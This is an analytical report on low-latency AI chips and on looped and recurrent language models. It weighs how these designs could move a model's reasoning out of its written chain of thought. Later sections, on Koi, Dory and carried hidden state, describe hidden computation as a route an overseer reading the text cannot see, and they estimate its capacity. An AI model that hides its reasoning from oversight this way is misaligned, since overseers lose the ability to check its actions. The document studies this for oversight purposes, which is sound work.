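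When Cerebras launched its public service in August 2024, it advertised 1,800 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 8B and 450 for Llama 3.1 70B. The smaller model fits on one wafer. The larger one has 140 GB of weights at two bytes each, so it needs at least four wafers, and some data has to move between them. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, Gwern cites a later benchmark of 1,500 tokens per second for a 70-billion-parameter Llama on Cerebras hardware.

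OpenAI already runs a commercial product, the fast coding model GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, on Cerebras wafers, according to Sacra's *Cerebras secures multiyear OpenAI inference agreement*. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux as saying that the model runs at more than 1,200 tokens per second.

### Taalas's fixed weights

Taalas, a Toronto startup, makes a separate chip for each model. The factory writes the weights into the chip's wiring as read-only memory, next to the circuits that use them. The Next Platform (2026) quotes the company as saying that SRAM on the same chip holds the KV cache and adapters (small sets of extra weights that customers can train to adjust the model).

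Taalas's first chip, HC1, contains Llama 3.1 8B. Ljubisa Bajic, the company's chief executive, reports in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that it generates 17,000 tokens per second for one user. This is the company's own figure, but anyone can try the chip through a public chatbot. Bajic says HC1 cost $30 million to develop and costs a twentieth as much to build as competing hardware. It is a single 815 mm² chip, and Taalas calls it a technology demonstrator.

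A finished chip can never run another model. HC1 also stores each weight in only 3 or 6 bits, which makes its answers noticeably worse, according to The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, whose author has worked for Taalas as a contractor. The next design, HC2, will use a standard 4-bit number format. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that HC2 is intended for models of about 20 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones.

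### Time per layer

Dividing the time per token by the number of layers gives a time per layer, which can be compared across these machines. The Llama models have 32 and 80 layers. The table uses an assumed 60 layers for Gemma 4 31B, close to the 62 in Gemma 3 27B.

| Machine | Model | Tokens per second, one user | Time per layer | Basis of the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | Llama 3.1 8B | about 230 | 130 µs | Taalas's comparison |
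| Groq, earlier chips | Llama 3.1 8B | about 600 | 52 µs | Taalas contractor |
| Cerebras, one wafer | Llama 3.1 8B | about 2,000 | 16 µs | Taalas contractor |
| Cerebras, at least four wafers | Llama 3.1 70B | 450 | 28 µs | maker, 2024 |
| Groq 3 LPX, 256 chips | Gemma 4 31B | 3,431 | 5 µs | independent test |
| Taalas HC1, one chip | Llama 3.1 8B | 17,000 | 1.8 µs | maker |

Reading the weights takes up little of LPX's time. At one byte per weight, a rack could read all of Gemma in less than 1 µs if all its chips worked together. Even if each layer sat on only about four chips, reading would take about 50 µs of the 291 µs per token. Most of the rest is delay, so further speedups would have to come from a shorter τ.

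The estimate of 5 µs per layer may be too low, because LPX probably used speculative decoding. On a set of coding tasks, NVIDIA measured a median of 4,767 tokens per second, with a fifth of the tasks above 5,520. A machine with completely predictable timing should run at nearly the same speed on every task if each pass produces one token. If the passes in the independent test produced three tokens on average, each layer took about 15 µs.

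### Other designs

Etched, another startup, has announced a chip called Sohu that can run only transformers. Its circuits fix the model's structure, and it loads the weights from HBM. Dropping support for other kinds of computation leaves more room for arithmetic but doesn't by itself shorten the wait for memory or other chips. MatX has announced a language-model chip that combines SRAM with HBM. That combination could suit looping if the SRAM were large enough for a looped block but too small for the whole model.

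Engineers can also stack memory directly on the processor, or put simple processors beside or inside the memory chips. Both mainly increase bandwidth and would do less for latency, because reading HBM accounts for at most about 1 µs of a delay that often exceeds 10 µs.

Stacking could also provide more fast memory, which is otherwise hard to get. SemiAnalysis reports that SRAM no longer becomes denser with each new manufacturing process. The chipmaker TSMC is therefore researching DRAM that it can build into the wiring layers above a chip's transistors.

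Analog processors would store each weight as the electrical conductance of a tiny component. When a chip applies voltages that represent the inputs, the currents add up in the wires and complete a whole matrix multiplication in one step. Photonic processors do something similar with light. Both can keep the weights in place, which would suit a looped block. But the chip has to spend time converting signals to digital form for steps such as choosing a token, and small analog errors could build up as a loop feeds its output back in.

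### Whether these chips favor loops

The Llama and Gemma speeds come from models without loops, so any benefit to looped models has to be calculated. All three kinds of machine would run loops much faster than ordinary GPUs. At HC1's 1.8 µs per layer, the looped 32-layer example would need 0.19 ms for its 104 executed layers, compared with 4.9 ms on one ordinary chip with a τ of 16 µs. But written tokens would speed up by at least as much. The example's 8 GB of weights would fit on one wafer or one LPX rack, so an extra loop would have no speed advantage over writing more text.

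A larger model could give loops an advantage. Take the earlier model with 100 layers and 1 TB of weights. A designer could put a looped block of 12 layers, or 120 GB, on one LPX rack and leave the other 88 layers on a Rubin rack. The Rubin rack needs about 7 µs to read each layer, plus perhaps 16 µs of delay. If LPX needs 5 µs per layer, an extra loop adds serial steps at 5 µs each. Another written token adds 100 steps at an average of

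(88 × 23 + 12 × 5) ÷ 100 ≈ 21 µs

Hidden steps would then be about four times as fast as written ones, or about 1.5 times as fast if LPX needs 15 µs per layer. With eight LPX racks, the whole model would fit in SRAM and the advantage would disappear. This estimate leaves out the KV cache, and the single rack would have only 8 GB left for it.

Nvidia's own arrangement wouldn't favor loops in this way, because it splits every layer between the two racks, with attention on one and the feed-forward step on the other. Each extra loop would repeat the exchanges between racks, just as another token would.

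Chips with predictable timing suit models that run a fixed number of loops, because the compiler can repeat the same schedule. A model that chose the number of loops for each token would be harder to schedule in advance.

Looping would also reduce the number of chips an operator needs. With a text of 128,000 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter Llama needs 183 GB for weights and cache, which takes five wafers. A model that stored a quarter of those layers and ran each four times would need 78 GB, which takes two. The cache, which looping doesn't shrink, accounts for more than half of the 78 GB.

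Fixed circuits suit looped models especially well because a looped block uses the same weights on every pass. An 80-billion-parameter model would need about four HC2 chips, while a model that ran 20 billion parameters four times could fit on one. The chip would need a connection from the end of the block back to its start and enough SRAM to hold the cache for every pass. Adapters could give each pass slightly different weights.

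This saving is largest when the chips have few users. If every layer has its own circuits, the four-chip version can process different users' tokens in different layers at the same time, producing about four times as many tokens in total. Looping would make a single fast stream of text cheaper, but it wouldn't reduce the cost per token on fully occupied chips.

Models that carry a hidden state between tokens would benefit mostly when reading prompts. At 1.8 µs per layer, a 32-layer model could read 100,000 tokens one after another in 6 seconds, instead of the 32 seconds calculated earlier for τ = 10 µs. Training would remain slow. A training chip with a delay of 5 µs would only cut the earlier estimate for top-to-bottom recurrence from two years to one, and HC1 can't train a model because its weights never change.

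### Gwern's ten ways to lower latency

Gwern, a writer on AI, argues that language models are still far from the physical limits of speed and lists ten ways to make them faster. Some of these would replace written reasoning, and others would speed it up.

| Way to lower latency | Effect on the chain of thought |
|---|---|
| 1. Change the task, for example with programming languages that need fewer tokens | can stay readable |
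| 2. Change the algorithm: stop early on easy steps, or run several short chains of thought in parallel and keep the best | stays readable |
| 3. Compress the chain of thought with terser wording or a larger vocabulary, or move it into internal numbers | shorter or hidden |
| 4. Train the model to do such internal reasoning in a few forward passes | hidden |
| 5. Shrink the model, or merge several layers into one wide layer | no direct effect |
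| 6. Run chips at higher clock speeds with stronger cooling | faster |
| 7. Build chips more specialized than Cerebras's | faster |
| 8. Fix the weights in the circuit | faster |
| 9. Retrain the model as a single mass of logic gates without separate layers | faster, but the internals become harder to study |
| 10. Use entirely different hardware, such as photonics | faster |

Gwern estimates that all of these together might cut a programming task that took Cerebras hardware 1,500 ms to about 10 ms.

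Users dislike waiting for a model to write out its reasoning, which is one reason to have it reason internally instead. Faster chips weaken that reason by shortening the wait. NVIDIA calculates that 5,000 tokens take 1.5 seconds at LPX's speed and 50 seconds at 100 tokens per second. But developers would again have a reason to favor internal reasoning if they wanted answers within milliseconds. Even HC1 can generate only 170 tokens in 10 ms, so a model that had to reason at length in that time would need to do much of it internally. Gwern doubts that anyone will need complicated programs that quickly.

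### Orders and deployment in 2026

In January 2026, OpenAI placed the largest known order for this kind of hardware, agreeing to use 750 megawatts of Cerebras systems. Cerebras (2026) called it the largest high-speed deployment in the world. The capacity will arrive in stages through 2028, according to TechInformed. Early reports valued the deal at more than $10 billion, and Sacra's *Cerebras Systems* now values it at $20 billion.

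Cerebras had $26 billion in outstanding orders at the end of September, a significant part of them from OpenAI (Wheatley, 2026, *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*). It has also signed deals with Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft, but its order backlog grew by only $1 billion in the quarter, which suggests those deals are small so far.

Deliveries are much smaller than the orders. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) gives the company's third-quarter revenue as $211 million. Cloud services brought in $142 million of this, more than three times as much as a year earlier, while hardware sales fell to $69 million. Customers thus mostly pay to use the chips by the token or the hour instead of buying them.

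Nvidia's LPX is at an earlier stage, and the cloud company Nebius is its first announced adopter. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, completed its purchase of Taalas on November 17, 2026. The price was about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on later conditions (박, 2026, *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*). AMD also plans to combine Cerebras chips with its own systems.

These figures don't show what share of the world's AI capacity the fast chips provide, but buyers mostly treat them as a premium service alongside GPUs. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, expects GPUs to keep most of the market because they can adapt to new models (권, 2026, *AMD, AI 추론용 맞춤칩 스타트업 '탈라스' 인수…엔비디아 추격*). A developer that wants to offer its main model everywhere therefore still has to make it run well on GPUs.

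### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good. It uses examples from the history of computing to show how unsuitable machines can make a good idea look like a failure. Hooker expected the problem to get worse as chips became more specialized, because researchers would find it harder to pursue unconventional ideas.

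The transformer's victory over recurrent networks partly fits this description, since much of its advantage came from using parallel chips well. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimized for transformers could now entrench that design and hold back alternatives such as text diffusion. Text diffusion has since become a less convincing example, because Google released an open-weight text diffusion model in June 2026, and Willison got at least 500 tokens per second from it on a service run by Nvidia.

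Models also shape hardware, because chipmakers design for the models that customers already use. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) makes this point by citing the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who held that a field's dominant way of thinking shapes its tools. The paper advises researchers to write software and algorithms for new kinds of hardware before that hardware is widely available, which would also give manufacturers a market to build for.

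Companies are investing in the fast, low-latency chips of 2026 because ordinary models already write long chains of thought. NVIDIA justifies LPX partly by pointing to the growing length of models' written reasoning and to agents that make many calls in a row. Taalas started with a popular open-weight transformer. Looped models would also benefit from these chips, even though nobody designed the chips for them.

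The hardware lottery therefore favors looped transformers over models with top-to-bottom recurrence. A looped transformer uses the same operations as an ordinary one, so it can use nearly all the hardware and software built for transformers, while a model with top-to-bottom recurrence can't use the parallel training that this hardware does best.

### Design times and hardware in 2030

Developing a new chip can take many years. More Than Moore reports that about seven years separated Groq's first chip from the one Nvidia now sells, with missed deadlines and possibly a failed version in between. Nvidia reached full production just eight months after the licensing deal because Groq had already designed most of the chip. Taalas released HC1 two and a half years after its founding.

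Adapting an existing design can be much faster. SiliconANGLE reports that only two of the more than 100 layers of a Taalas chip change from one model to the next, and the company says it can turn a new model into hardware in two months. The first product doesn't yet confirm this. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, noted that its model dated from July 2024, 19 months before the launch, and suspected a long lead time. Taalas may have spent part of those months developing the design that later models will reuse.

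AI may also shorten the process. Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026) argues that AI agents are sharply reducing the cost of starting a new chip design. Manufacturing and testing would still take time even if design were nearly free.

If a company started work on a new kind of chip in January 2027, its first product would appear in mid-2029 if it took as long as Taalas did, or in 2034 if it took as long as Groq. Most of the hardware in use in 2030 will therefore probably come from designs that already exist or are under way. This need not delay looped models, because GPUs, LPUs and Cerebras's wafers need only new software to run them, and Taalas could build one into a later chip. A processor designed specifically to train models with token-to-token recurrence would be a riskier investment. To have it in wide use by 2030, a company would probably have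 to start within the next year or so, before it knew whether anyone would want to train such models at scale.

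## Training experiments on models that loop their layers

Whether developers will want to run looped models on this hardware depends on how much looping improves a model, and the measured improvement depends on what the looped model is compared with. In experiments so far, looped models have nearly always done better than ordinary models with the same number of parameters, which do less arithmetic per token. They have usually done worse than ordinary models that do the same amount of arithmetic, which have more distinct weights. Few experiments have compared the two at equal time, where the result also depends on the machine and on how much text each model writes.

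### Building and training a looped model

Most looped models have three parts. A first group of layers, the prelude, processes the text once. A middle block then runs r times, and a last group, the coda, turns the final state into a prediction. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, write this as

e = P(s),  h<sub>t+1</sub> = R(h<sub>t</sub>, e),  p = C(h<sub>r</sub>)

where s is the text, h is the state, and P, R and C are the prelude, the looped block and the coda. The block receives the prelude's output e again on every pass. This is called input injection, and it saves the state from having to carry the whole prompt through every loop.

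Two models from 2025 became the standard examples. Huginn, by Geiping and colleagues, has a prelude, a coda and input injection, and starts its loop from random numbers. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Ouro, which loops its entire stack of layers and has none of those three parts.

Huang and colleagues turned an Ouro-style model into a Huginn-style one step by step. Each version had 730 million parameters, executed 112 layers and trained on 336 billion tokens. Adding a prelude and a coda raised the score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 20.8% to 32.8%. Adding input injection then raised the score on MBPP+, a programming test, by 4.2 points but lowered the MATH-500 score by 3.6 points. Starting from random numbers did not consistently help. The complete Huginn-style model beat the Ouro-style one on all ten tests.

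Developers usually vary the loop count during training so that one model can run with different numbers of loops. *One Model to Loop Them All* (Ladhak, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) found that a model always trained with the same count performs worse at any other. But varying the count can weaken the model when it runs with only one loop. Huginn, which averaged 32 loops in training, scored 34.9% on a simple science quiz with one loop, while an unlooped counterpart scored 46.4%.

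Ladhak and colleagues, at Nvidia, call this loss the one-loop tax, and they nearly eliminated it with two changes. First, the model learns how far each loop should move the state:

new state = old state + β × (block's output − old state)

where the model computes β separately for each token and each number in the state. Second, a tenth of the machines always train with one loop, so nearly every adjustment to the weights takes that case into account. They also tell the block which loop it is on, which improves the later loops.

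Looped training can also become unstable, because any growth in the state compounds from one loop to the next. Prairie and colleagues studied a simplified, linear version of the loop, h<sub>t+1</sub> = Ah<sub>t</sub> + Be. If A stretches the state by 10% in some direction, 32 loops stretch it 21-fold. Their model, Parcae, restricts A so that it shrinks the state in every direction. They tried five learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the weights. Parcae trained successfully at all five, the original Huginn-style design only at the lowest, and a version of that design with extra normalization only at the lowest two.

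Truncated backpropagation saves arithmetic and memory by running the backward pass through only the last few loops. Parcae runs it through half the average number of loops, and *Dory1.0-4B* (Fishman, Sun and colleagues, 2026) runs it through only the last one.

Fixed-point training, the method in *Solve the Loop*, uses only the state h* at which the loop settles, where h* = R(h*, e). Differentiating this equation with respect to the weights θ gives

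∂h*/∂θ = (I − ∂R/∂h)<sup>−1</sup> ∂R/∂θ

where I is the identity matrix. Every term depends only on the final state, which is why the memory needed doesn't grow with the loop count. The method works only if the loop actually settles.

### Equal parameters and equal arithmetic in one experiment

Huang and colleagues also trained two unlooped models on the same text. One had 28 layers and as many parameters as the looped models. The other had 112 layers, so it did about as much arithmetic per token as the looped models but had four times as many parameters.

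| Test | Unlooped, 28 layers | Ouro-style, 28 layers run as 112 | Huginn-style, 28 layers run as 112 | Unlooped, 112 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | 29.1 | 55.0 | 60.7 | 64.2 |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 12.8 | 20.8 | 27.4 | 47.6 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 39.9 | 46.3 | 48.5 | 54.9 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 25.2 | 28.5 | 29.0 | 38.8 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 35.2 | 41.0 | 45.2 | 51.1 |

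On all ten tests in the study, the Huginn-style model beat the 28-layer model and lost to the 112-layer model. It closed 90% of the gap between those two models on GSM8K, but only 28% on TriviaQA. A likely reason is that TriviaQA tests recall of facts, which a model has to store in its weights, and looping adds no weights.

The gap was much smaller for mixture-of-experts models, averaging 1.7 points over nine tests, compared with 5.0 for the models without experts. After 500 billion tokens of training, an unlooped model with 32 billion parameters led a looped one with 8 billion on seven of ten tests. The looped model scored higher on GSM8K, 83.6% to 80.8%, and on a reading test, and tied on MATH-500. It was 8 points behind on TriviaQA. Huang and colleagues didn't repeat their runs with different random seeds, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

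### How many layers a loop is worth

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, tried to express the value of a loop as a single number. They trained 116 models with loop counts of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Every model executed 20 layers, with two in the prelude, two in the coda and 16 in between. The middle 16 were all different in the unlooped models, while the looped models ran eight layers twice, four layers four times or two layers eight times. At a given width, the models therefore did almost the same amount of arithmetic per token, but those with more loops had fewer parameters.

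They then fitted the formula

L = E + A(N<sub>once</sub> + r<sup>φ</sup>N<sub>rec</sub>)<sup>−α</sup> + BD<sup>−β</sup>

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts unseen text, and D is the number of training tokens. N<sub>once</sub> counts the parameters that run once per token, and N<sub>rec</sub> counts those in the looped block. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. When r = 1, the formula is the standard scaling law for ordinary models.

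The exponent φ measures how much looping adds, on a scale where 0 means the extra passes add nothing and 1 means running a block four times is as good as having four different blocks. Schwethelm and colleagues estimated φ at 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53.

A model might have four ordinary layers and four that run four times, with about 50 million parameters per layer. Since 4<sup>0.46</sup> is 1.89, the looped layers count as 7.6 layers, and the whole model as 11.6. It stores 410 million parameters, including a small layer for input injection, and predicts text as well as an unlooped model with 580 million. But it executes 20 layers, so it needs as much arithmetic to run, or to train on a given text, as an unlooped model with 1 billion parameters.

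Looping makes a model perform as if it were about 40% larger when compared with an unlooped model that has the same number of parameters, but about 40% smaller when compared with one that does the same amount of arithmetic. On an ordinary chip with room for both models, a comparison at equal time would give a similar result to the one at equal arithmetic, because the time per token depends on the number of layers executed.

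The value of φ depends on the design and training method. The table shows how many different blocks one looped block is worth.

| Training method or design | φ | Two loops | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated backpropagation | 0.38 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Basic method | 0.46 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Hyperconnections | 0.65 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| As good as new layers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

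Truncated backpropagation made each loop less useful, lowering φ, but still improved the models at equal training arithmetic. It saved about 30% of the arithmetic per token, so the same total covered more training text.

Hyperconnections keep two parallel copies of the state and mix them between loops. Two-loop models with hyperconnections matched or beat the unlooped models at some training budgets, but the unlooped models didn't have hyperconnections, which might have improved them too.

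With the basic method, the best four-loop models had losses 0.05 to 0.08 higher than the best unlooped ones. Schwethelm and colleagues also trained one pair of models with about 20 times as much arithmetic as their largest earlier runs. The four-loop model's loss was 0.061 higher, so the gap had not changed noticeably.

A small difference in loss does not necessarily mean worse reasoning. Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference between looped and unlooped models on math and reasoning tasks. They also cite earlier comparisons in which looped models, using the same amount of arithmetic as unlooped ones, did worse on knowledge tasks but as well or better on reasoning tasks.

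### Parcae's scaling law

Prairie and colleagues kept the number of parameters fixed and asked how to divide a larger training budget between more loops and more text. They found that both should increase, each as a power of the budget. This is compatible with the results of Schwethelm and colleagues, because when φ is between 0 and 1, an extra loop helps if the number of parameters is fixed, but a new layer would help more for the same amount of arithmetic.

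The paper's largest looped model had 1.3 billion parameters and scored 2.99 points higher on one collection of tests, and 1.18 points higher on a broader one, than an unlooped model with the same number of parameters and the same training text. It reached up to 87.5% of the quality of an unlooped model twice its size. The looped model used more arithmetic than the unlooped model of the same size, so these results show gains at equal parameter count only.

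Prairie and colleagues also found that the benefit of adding loops to a finished model decays exponentially. Each loop removes roughly the same fraction of the improvement that is still possible. Ladhak and colleagues reported losses for a model with half a billion parameters that fit this description well:

| Loops | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.6830 | 1.6391 | 1.6299 | 1.6278 | 1.6273 |
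| Improvement over one loop fewer | – | 0.0439 | 0.0092 | 0.0021 | 0.0005 |

Each improvement is between a fifth and a quarter of the one before. If that continued, all further loops together would improve the loss by less than 0.0002.

### Koi-4B and Dory

Most early looped models were research models that only predicted text. In October and November 2026, Nvidia researchers presented two looped models, Koi-4B and Dory1.0-4B, that had gone through the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. Each has about 4 billion parameters and runs with one to four loops.

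Before building Koi, Ladhak and colleagues tested their method against unlooped models with the same parameters and training text. The figures are average scores on ten tests.

| Model | Unlooped | One loop | Two loops | Three loops | Four loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 65.7 | 65.1 | 70.9 | 72.1 | 72.4 |
| 30 billion parameters with experts, 300 billion tokens | 65.0 | 66.1 | 70.2 | 70.4 | 70.8 |

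The looped models ran once per token for the first three quarters of training, so the researchers estimate that they needed only 16% more training arithmetic. The gains are large at equal parameter counts, but the study did not include larger unlooped models that matched the looped models' arithmetic per token at two or more loops.

The researchers trained Koi-4B itself on 7 trillion tokens. They ran it on the tests in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which cover office work, programming, science and factual knowledge, and estimated its score on the index. The times in the table come from measurements of the smaller 4-billion-parameter experiment on one H100. Multiplying these times by Koi's output length gives the time per response.

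| Loops | Index score | Output length | Time per token | Time per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | – | 1× | 1× |
| 2 | 26 | 21.8% shorter | 1.36× | 1.06× |
| 3 | 28 | 29.5% shorter | – | – |
| 4 | 29 | 32.7% shorter | 2.06× | about 1.4× |

Running four loops executes 2.38 times as many layers as running one, but time grew by a smaller factor. This is partly because the model chooses each token only once, however many loops it runs.

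The second loop raised the score by 8 points and added only 6% to the time per response. This is the most favorable result for loops at nearly equal time, but it compares Koi only with itself, because Ladhak and colleagues didn't train an unlooped model on the same 7 trillion tokens. With one loop, Koi matched Qwen3.5-4B, an unlooped model of the same size, and with two it matched Gemma 4 26B-A4B. Gemma stores 26 billion parameters but uses only about 4 billion per token, so on a machine with enough memory it should need less arithmetic per token than Koi with two loops. The models were also trained on different data.

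Ladhak and colleagues see the shorter outputs as a sign that hidden computation is replacing written reasoning. Results from Dory suggest that this is only part of the explanation. On a test of office tasks, Dory wrote 212,000 tokens per attempt with one loop and 85,000 with four. The number of turns, or steps in which the model acts and sees the result, fell from 116 to 49, while the tokens per turn fell by only 5%. Most of the saving therefore came from taking fewer turns, which a more capable model without loops might also do. On a banking test, the number of turns hardly changed, but each turn became 18% shorter. Only shorter turns give an overseer less explanation for each action.

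Fishman and colleagues also estimated the arithmetic per task by multiplying tokens by executed layers. On four agent tests, two loops took 1.03 to 1.25 times as much arithmetic as one, and four loops took 1.07 to 2.04 times as much. These estimates leave out reads of the growing KV cache and do not measure running time.

### Sharing the cache between loops

Koi and Dory can share one KV cache across loops by overwriting each layer's keys and values on every pass, so that only the last loop's entries remain. With four loops and a text of 128,000 tokens, this reduces Koi's cache from 7.5 to 3.0 GiB, the same size as with one loop. Sharing the cache saves memory capacity but not bandwidth, because every loop still reads it.

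Sharing the cache across loops requires no further training, but an early loop now reads keys and values from the last loop, which it never did in training. With four loops, sharing changed Koi's scores by −3.0 to +2.3 points and Dory's by −2.1 to +0.4. Performance fell more on long tasks. On the office-task test, Koi failed to finish 52 of 220 tasks with the shared cache and 12 with separate caches, mostly because it ran out of time. Sharing also weakens the limit on hidden depth.

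### Mixture-of-Loops

*Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from Ouro's, changes the looped model so that it can decode with only one pass per token. In an ordinary looped model, a token's second pass needs the result of its first. Mixture-of-Loops removes this dependency by starting each loop again from the token itself and letting it read the previous loop's results only for earlier tokens. Once the model has processed those earlier tokens, a new token can use their results immediately.

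The design also has a fixed point, where further loops over a known text would change nothing. The first token's state would stop changing by the second loop, and each later token's state would settle at most one loop after those before it. Enough parallel loops would therefore give exactly the same result as reading the tokens one by one. Training uses only two loops and assumes that their result is close enough to this one. In a test on about 7,000 predictions, one pass per token was almost as accurate as two.

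The recommended version loops only the first half of its layers and uses the second half to make predictions. With 700 million parameters, it reached an unlooped model's final loss after 233 billion tokens instead of 400 billion, which Zhu and colleagues call 1.7 times the token efficiency. But training with two loops takes about twice as much arithmetic per token, so the looped model needed roughly 16% more arithmetic in total. In their smallest models, a training step took 982 milliseconds with this design and 494 without loops.

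After training on the full 400 billion tokens, the looped model averaged 59.1% on ten tests, compared with 56.6% for the unlooped one. The gain was 1.4 points for models with 1.5 billion parameters and 2.1 points for mixture-of-experts models with 3 billion. These scores come from running both loops, not from the faster method.

Zhu and colleagues measured decoding speed on models with about 113 million parameters. A looped model using the faster method took 996.6 ms to read a 4,096-token prompt and perform 64 decoding steps, compared with 1,000.6 ms for an unlooped model and 1,974 ms for an ordinary two-loop model. The first two models each execute 12 layers per new token, so the earlier formula predicts similar times for them. Models this small spend most of their time on fixed delays, so the measurement is weak evidence of how memory reads would affect a large model.

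This speed comes from passing the looped layers' results on to later tokens, so hidden computation can build up along the text. The fast method reads prompts in parallel and uses single passes only for new tokens, because reading a 4,096-token prompt one token at a time took 46 seconds, while two parallel passes took 0.03 seconds.

### Other ways to make loops cheaper

Some methods run several loops at once instead of removing them. Zhu and colleagues describe two besides their own. Parallel Loop Transformer processes different loops of neighboring tokens at the same time. LoopFold predicts the inputs to later loops, runs several loops together and then corrects the result. Like InfuseLoop, both should help less on a machine serving many users.

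Dory can act as its own draft model in speculative decoding, drafting four tokens with one loop each and checking them with four loops. It completed requests 1.11 to 1.53 times as fast this way as when every token took four loops in sequence.

*Allocating Recurrent Compute in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a model that repeats only the part of each layer that moves information between tokens and runs the feed-forward part once. With four loops, this takes 43% less arithmetic than repeating whole layers. On a programmable chip far smaller than those in data centers, the looped model ran about as fast as an unlooped one, at 152.3 tokens per second compared with 152.2. The chip probably did the extra arithmetic while it was waiting for weights from memory.

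In mixture-of-experts models, later loops can reuse the first loop's choice of experts. Ladhak and colleagues found that this shortened training steps without lowering average scores. But Huang and colleagues found lower accuracy on all six tests when they made an already trained model reuse its choices over eight loops. Ladhak and colleagues may have had better results because they trained their model to reuse choices from the start of looping and used fewer loops.

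| Method | Saving | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing the KV cache in Koi, four loops | 60% less cache | memory |
| Drafting with one loop and checking with four in Dory | 1.11–1.53 times as fast | time on a machine |
| One pass per token in Mixture-of-Loops | 32% less time than the same design with two loops | time on a machine |
| Repeating only part of each layer, four loops | 43% less | count of arithmetic |
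| Reusing the choice of experts | 11.7% shorter training steps, 1.2% less time to run the model | time on a machine |
| Truncated backpropagation | about 30% less per training token | count of arithmetic |

These savings don't simply multiply. Fishman and colleagues, for example, tested fast drafting with separate caches for each loop, not with the shared cache.

### When more loops stop helping

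The second loop accounted for 79% of the improvement between one and four loops in the 4-billion-parameter experiment, and for 87% in the larger mixture-of-experts experiment. This may be partly because the models had less training on later loops. Only 22.5% of the examples in the looped part of training reached a fourth loop.

Running a model with more loops than it was trained with rarely helps and can make it worse. Before its training as an assistant, Dory had trained with at most four loops. At that stage it scored 69.4% on MATH-500 with four loops, 68.4% with six and 69.4% with eight. Ladhak and colleagues found that models trained with a single fixed number of loops got worse when run with more. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Training-Free Looped Transformers* that simply repeating layers in a finished, unlooped model also usually makes it worse.

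Extra loops also do little for factual knowledge. Dory correctly answered about 10% of the questions on a difficult knowledge test whether it ran one, two or four loops, though it gave slightly fewer wrong answers with more than one loop.

The arithmetic needed for training is easier to reduce. The researchers estimate that using several loops throughout training increased it by 79% for the half-billion-parameter model. Starting the loops in the last quarter of training increased it by only 20% and kept 84% of the benefit. A developer could therefore train a mostly ordinary model and decide late whether to add loops, if the design allows for them from the start.

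### What may carry over to the largest models

The strongest evidence comparing looped and unlooped models at equal arithmetic comes from very small experiments. Schwethelm and colleagues' largest run used about 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, roughly 500,000 times fewer than the largest runs of 2024. Koi's pretraining used about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> by a simple estimate, still about a thousand times fewer than those runs. The gap between looped and unlooped models was fairly stable over the range that Schwethelm and colleagues tested. But the largest runs are so far outside that range that even a small change in φ with scale could matter a great deal. Better designs could also raise φ, as hyperconnections did.

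The finding most likely to hold is that looping existing layers improves a model, but less than adding new layers does. Looping is therefore attractive on a phone or laptop, where memory is limited and a new layer may not fit. Large AI companies can spread the weights across many chips, so the comparison at equal arithmetic matters more to them. They can also use mixture-of-experts models instead, which add parameters without adding arithmetic. Huang and colleagues found that the two methods can be combined with a modest loss in quality, and the combination would be more useful if memory remained expensive.

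None of these experiments shows whether a leading developer should spend a fixed amount of time on loops or on a longer chain of thought. Sukthanker and Cameron's test came close, but their models had little training with loops. A better test would give a large looped model and an unlooped one the same data, the same training budget and the same time to answer.

If the largest models use loops, they will probably use few, because each loop adds the same amount of computation but returns fall quickly after the second. Hidden depth would then grow at most fourfold, unless the loops shared a cache. The limited looping reported for Astra would be consistent with this.

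## Experiments on models that carry hidden state between tokens

A model that carries a hidden state from each token to the next gains hidden depth as the text grows, so a developer cannot state a limit in advance, as they can for a model that adds depth with four loops. Token-to-token recurrence is therefore the design that matters most for oversight.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that a carried state doesn't increase the total number of serial steps during decoding. An ordinary transformer takes just as many, but the result of each pass through its layers has to go through a token that people can read. A carried state gives the result a second route that an overseer reading the text can't see.

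The second route adds very little computation at inference, because the model has already computed the state before it processes the next token. Wang and colleagues combine the state with the next token using two matrix multiplications, which add less than 1% to the arithmetic of a forward pass. Existing chips can therefore run such a model about as fast as an ordinary one, but sequential training is still the main obstacle.

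### How much a hidden state can carry

In Gemma 3 1B, a hidden state can hold about a thousand times as much information as a token. The ratio is larger in models with longer states. A token from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries about 18 bits, while a state of 8,000 numbers with 16 bits each can hold 128,000 bits, or about 7,000 times as much. Using 1% of that capacity would pass on as much information as about 70 tokens of text.

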